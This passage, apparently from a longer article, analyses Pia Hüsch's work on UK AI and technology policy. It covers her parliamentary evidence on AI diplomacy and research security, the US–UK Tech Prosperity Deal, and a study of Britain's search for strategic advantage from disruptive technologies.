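Cooperation between Russia and North Korea would also be harder to justify as a priority for the Cyber Dialogue, the regular talks between British and South Korean officials. Around 50 officials attended the fourth round in London on 6 November 2024, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK and South Korea strengthen cybersecurity cooperation*. The authors wrote their article with the next round in mind, which was planned for the first half of 2026. The question would still be reasonable to study, and the RUSI paper lists it among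 its suggested subjects for joint research. But RUSI's press release goes further than the cyber evidence when it says that North Korea's growing skill and its closer ties with Moscow have made cyber collaboration "strategically urgent", and North Korea's own record is a stronger argument for urgency.

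## AI and UK technology policy

Most of Hüsch's work on AI and technology policy concerns the choices Britain faces because it has far less money and computing power than the United States and China. It has to decide what to build for itself, what to buy and whom to rely on.

### Evidence on AI and diplomacy

Hüsch gave evidence to MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 October 2023, eight days before Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023), lists three other witnesses: Michael Ambühl, a former Swiss diplomat; Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ambühl and Bjola began by discussing how foreign ministries could use AI. Hüsch spoke mainly in the second half, when the MPs turned to risk and regulation.

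Bostrom told the committee that increasingly powerful AI would pose significant risks, including to human survival. Hüsch said she appreciated such concerns, but she thought that big technology companies were encouraging the focus on existential risk, and that this focus could lead people to overlook harms already happening. She listed bias in decision-making, loss of privacy, data theft, disinformation and manipulation. When Bob Seely, a Conservative MP, suggested that she feared Big Brother more than the killer machines of the *Terminator* films, she replied "neither".

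She therefore took a position on which risks deserve more attention, but did not say how likely she thought a catastrophe was. The companies' interest in the subject is a good reason to check their claims about it. It does not show that those claims are wrong, and Bostrom's university institute had worked on AI risk for about 15 years.

Hüsch said that existing law, such as data protection, could already address the harms she listed. She also thought governments risked repeating their mistake with social media platforms, which they left largely unregulated while disinformation spread. She saw "a certain irony" in the same companies now advising governments not to regulate AI. These views are compatible if existing law is only a starting point, but she did not say which new rules AI needed.

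She called international cooperation on AI regulation "pivotal" but saw no chance of a treaty in the immediate future. In her thesis, she similarly thought governments were unlikely to agree more detailed rules for low-intensity cyber operations. She still wanted Britain to take part in the AI talks. China had announced its own global AI governance initiative the week before, and she warned that China and Russia had used UN discussions of cyberspace to pursue their strategic aims.

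Hüsch advised Britain to set out its general principles on AI in detail, so that other countries would see how they differ from China's. Chinese and British officials could both say that they wanted to limit the risks of AI without holding back innovation, but they would mean different things by "risk", because China's rules are partly designed to protect social order and the stability of the regime.

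Bostrom also had doubts about a detailed global plan, mainly because the technology was changing so fast. He proposed starting with narrow agreements, for example on tests to ensure that AI models cannot help people make biological weapons. Hüsch put more weight on technical standards, the shared specifications that allow products from different makers to work together. She told MPs that standards are "never free of values", although negotiators often treat them as apolitical, which makes agreement easier. She praised Britain's AI standards hub and wanted the government to fund and staff its work in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where China has been active.

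The chair asked whether there should be a global hub for AI regulation. Hüsch welcomed the idea of an international body but did not think its form was decisive, and preferred to fund existing forums properly before adding more meetings to full calendars.

### Evidence on research security

Hüsch's second hearing, on 15 July 2025, was part of an inquiry into science diplomacy. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2025) records her evidence alongside that of James Black of RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. Much of the evidence concerned dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, a university team may be developing a sensor for hospitals without knowing that a foreign army would also want it.

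Her main complaint was that the government expects academics to judge security risks without the information they need. Her example was the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers examine and block certain deals on security grounds and leaves universities to assess their own collaborations and investments. The intelligence agencies know far more about the threats, but she described the national security community as insular. It had begun to brief universities, but a briefing for senior managers may never reach laboratory researchers, who are thinking about publications, promotion and their next grant.

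The most prominent public warning Hüsch could find came from the security service MI5 in April 2024. She wanted such warnings to be more frequent and more specific, and she welcomed plans to give some academics security clearance.

Academics can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team for help, but Hüsch said it was "fairly poorly staffed" for the number of requests it received. When George Freeman, a former science minister, asked who should police research security, Hüsch did not name a body but said it would be wrong to leave the decision to "one academic in an office somewhere in the basement of a Scottish university", especially while Britain had no comprehensive China policy.

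Hüsch said that British research institutions were not well protected against cyber-attack. She said university networks tend to grow piecemeal and depend on old systems that nobody has the money to update. She had no figures for this, but Black agreed and said the same of small companies. Hüsch also advised against protecting only the obviously sensitive laboratories. Researchers in quantum encryption probably know their work matters to national security, but an attacker can steal an ordinary student's password and move through the network from there.

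The MPs then asked which of the technologies listed in the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review presented the greatest risk. Hüsch said her biggest worry was yet another long list, because "If everything is a priority, nothing is." She wanted the government to name particular uses of AI and to say where it would rely on partners. She was also unimpressed by Britain's third place in some technology rankings, because the gap to second place was so large.

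The chair's last example was the "digital targeting web", a planned military network that would link targets, weapons and decision-makers. Hüsch said that its supply chain could not be truly sovereign, meaning free of dependence on foreign governments and companies. Black agreed, and said the government could limit the danger by avoiding contracts that tie it to one supplier, keeping control of the underlying data, securing the right to modify the system and training the armed forces to manage without it.

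### What makes an AI leader

Three weeks later, in *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?* (2025), Hüsch proposed five factors for comparing countries: economic and private-sector strength, innovation, adoption, regulation and technology diplomacy. She wrote the paper for a symposium on relations between the EU and Japan.

Economic strength matters most in Hüsch's account, and she ranks the United States first and China second on it. Smaller countries can still do well on other factors. Estonia, for example, could be quick to use AI in its public services because it already runs them digitally. But Hüsch accepts that a country that only adopts AI remains a consumer of other countries' technology, and that diplomacy cannot make a country a leader without another strength, such as China's economic power. She gives no method for weighing these unequal factors, so they are more useful as a checklist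 than as a way to rank countries.

Hüsch treated regulation partly as a way to compete, since stable rules can attract AI companies. In 2023 she had stressed the dangers of leaving the companies alone, but she was answering MPs' questions about those dangers, so the shift in emphasis may reflect the question more than a change of mind. She still doubted voluntary commitments, which she thought governments could easily drop under economic or national pressure. Britain had gone from five voluntary principles to promising binding rules for the most advanced models, but in August 2025 it was still unclear what these would involve.

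She was also less positive about the AI summits. She thought the 2023 summit in Britain had put London and AI safety on the international agenda, but that its legacy was unclear. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. She reported that observers saw Britain's refusal as a strong concession to the Trump administration.

### The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal

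In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, American companies announced large investments in Britain alongside an agreement between the two governments called the Tech Prosperity Deal. Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning, a RUSI Research Analyst, assessed them in RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*

They put the investment in AI infrastructure at more than £30 billion. Microsoft promised £22 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure, working with Nvidia and the British company Nscale. Nvidia promised £11 billion for AI data centres and quantum technologies, and Google promised £5 billion for a data centre in Hertfordshire. The three sums total £38 billion but may overlap, because Nvidia is also a partner in Microsoft's project. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, a critical analysis of the deal, gives a much higher figure of $200 billion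 without breaking it down.

Keir Starmer, the prime minister, presented the deal as a "generational" advance in relations with the United States that would bring jobs, innovation and better healthcare. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning accept part of this case. The government had published an ambitious AI plan in January 2025 without settling how to pay for it. American money would give Britain more computing power and keep it relevant in AI, which they call "a success", and they do not consider Chinese investment an acceptable alternative.

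They worry mainly about control, and ask how sovereign the infrastructure can be if American companies pay for, design, build and run it. A company's interests may differ from Britain's, and its chief executive may fall out with the US government or do as it asks. They cite Elon Musk's boast that he could collapse Ukraine's front line by cutting off Starlink, his satellite internet service.

Hüsch and Williams-Dunning also ask what the companies received in return. American technology companies have lobbied against British online safety law, and Trump has suggested tariffs on countries that tax digital services. The pair estimate that £4.4–5.2 billion of British revenue over the government's term could be at risk. They attribute this revenue to the "Digital Services Act", an EU law, but evidently mean Britain's Digital Services Tax. Just Security reports that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary,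 said the deal did not cover digital tax. On AI safety, Hüsch and Williams-Dunning warn of possible trade-offs but do not identify any rule or commitment that the government might give up.

Hüsch wrote in *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments* that "without US funding, the UK cannot fulfil its own tech ambitions." She thought this dependence contrasted directly with Britain's wish for sovereign technology, and that the timing of the announcements showed how closely the investments were tied to the Trump administration.

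The two critiques differ on how much choice Britain had. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning think the government needs foreign capital and has few sources of it. The Just Security analysis argues that Britain's research, talent and data put it in a relatively strong position, and that it gave up its independence too early. But building data centres still requires capital, and the analysis does not identify another investor on this scale. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning do not name one either, although they call for a discussion of other "trusted" sources of capital. If Britain cannot avoid the dependence, the terms matter more, and the precautions Black suggested for military systems would make sense here too.

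According to press reports in December 2025, the US government suspended talks on the deal over wider trade disagreements with Britain. The effect on the companies' own investments was less clear. The suspension fits Hüsch's warning about relying on money so closely tied to one administration.

### The search for strategic advantage

*UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (Hüsch and Buckley, 2025), Hüsch's longest study of technology policy, came out in October 2025, a month after the deal. She and Natasha Buckley, a lecturer in cyber security at Cranfield University, spent 12 months examining how Britain tries to gain an advantage from AI, quantum technologies, space and future telecommunications. The UK government paid for the study.

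The researchers reviewed published material and interviewed 57 people: 30 from the public sector, including the intelligence agencies, 14 academics, 10 from private companies and three from think tanks or civil society. They also held a roundtable with private-sector participants in December 2024. All the interviews were anonymous and unclassified.

Their central finding is that the government has no agreed definition of the "strategic advantage" it is trying to secure. RAND has suggested that a state has strategic advantage when it is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a particular contest. That definition only helps if the state knows its objectives. British policy does not make clear whether the aim is to lead in research, to sell more products or to make better use of technology that others invented.

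These aims can conflict. A government may restrict exports of a technology to keep it from an adversary, which leaves the company that makes it with fewer customers and less growth. Companies at the roundtable said that such restrictions, along with problems over security clearances, could discourage them from developing sovereign technology.

Hüsch and Buckley nonetheless call strategic advantage a realistic ambition for Britain. This claim seems hard to test while the term remains undefined, and they acknowledge that the lack of concrete aims makes success difficult to measure.

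The paper argues that Britain should stop thinking of itself as a technology superpower and become a medium-sized partner that is important in some fields. It says the government should prioritise by naming the technologies and uses it cares about and, as the Netherlands does, those it does not. Hüsch made the same argument to MPs in July, but the paper gives more evidence for it. The paper does not say which technologies Britain should drop, and it groups its more than 40 recommendations under three broad priorities without ranking them.

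Several recommendations are meant to help the security agencies explain what they need. One is to publish more "problem books", which turn a secret mission into a technical problem that outsiders can work on. Another is to expand the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, because private investors take more interest in a start-up when the government is its first customer. Other recommendations include funding that lasts ten years or more and a new home for the work of the National Security Technology and Innovation Exchange, a coordinating body that closed in January 2025.

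They recommend a larger Research Collaboration Advice Team to support universities. Interviewees had found the team valuable but small and hard to reach, which supports what Hüsch told the committee. One academic did not share her concern about security and thought the fear of espionage was overblown, because anything stolen from a British laboratory would be published within a year anyway. That argument is weaker for work that a company or government intends to keep secret.

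On AI safety, the paper recommends that Britain build on its reputation despite changes in American policy, and keep talking to China as far as security allows. Several interviewees said that Britain had fallen behind on standards, especially compared with China, but specialists thought it was doing well for its size. One called the security fears about Chinese influence "hyped and overplayed", and said that the International Organization for Standardization, which matters more for AI than the ITU does, was harder to manipulate. This somewhat weakens the case Hüsch made in 2023 for concentrating on bodies such as the ITU.

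A few interviewees rejected the idea of a technology race. One objected that it assumes Britain has the option of not being left behind. An academic called it a "nationalistic argument that misunderstands how science works", because science depends on collaboration. Black had also warned MPs in July that talk of an arms race could discourage countries from working together on AI safety. Hüsch and Buckley report the objections but still write about a "global race for technology", as Hüsch did in her other publications that year.

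Most interviewees thought Britain was doing less well than China, but the authors could not establish why some disagreed. Some interviewees may have known classified information, and others may have been expressing their politics. Readers cannot check because the interviewees are anonymous. Many interviewees also knew little about other countries' policies, so the authors present the examples of foreign best practice only as a starting point for research.

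The call for more openness is probably biased, because intelligence officials who agree to talk to a think tank are likely to favour openness more than colleagues who refuse. Some of the secrecy may also be better justified than it looks from outside, and an unclassified study cannot determine whether it is. But the companies and academics who complained that they did not know what the agencies wanted were describing their own experience, which did not require access to secrets.
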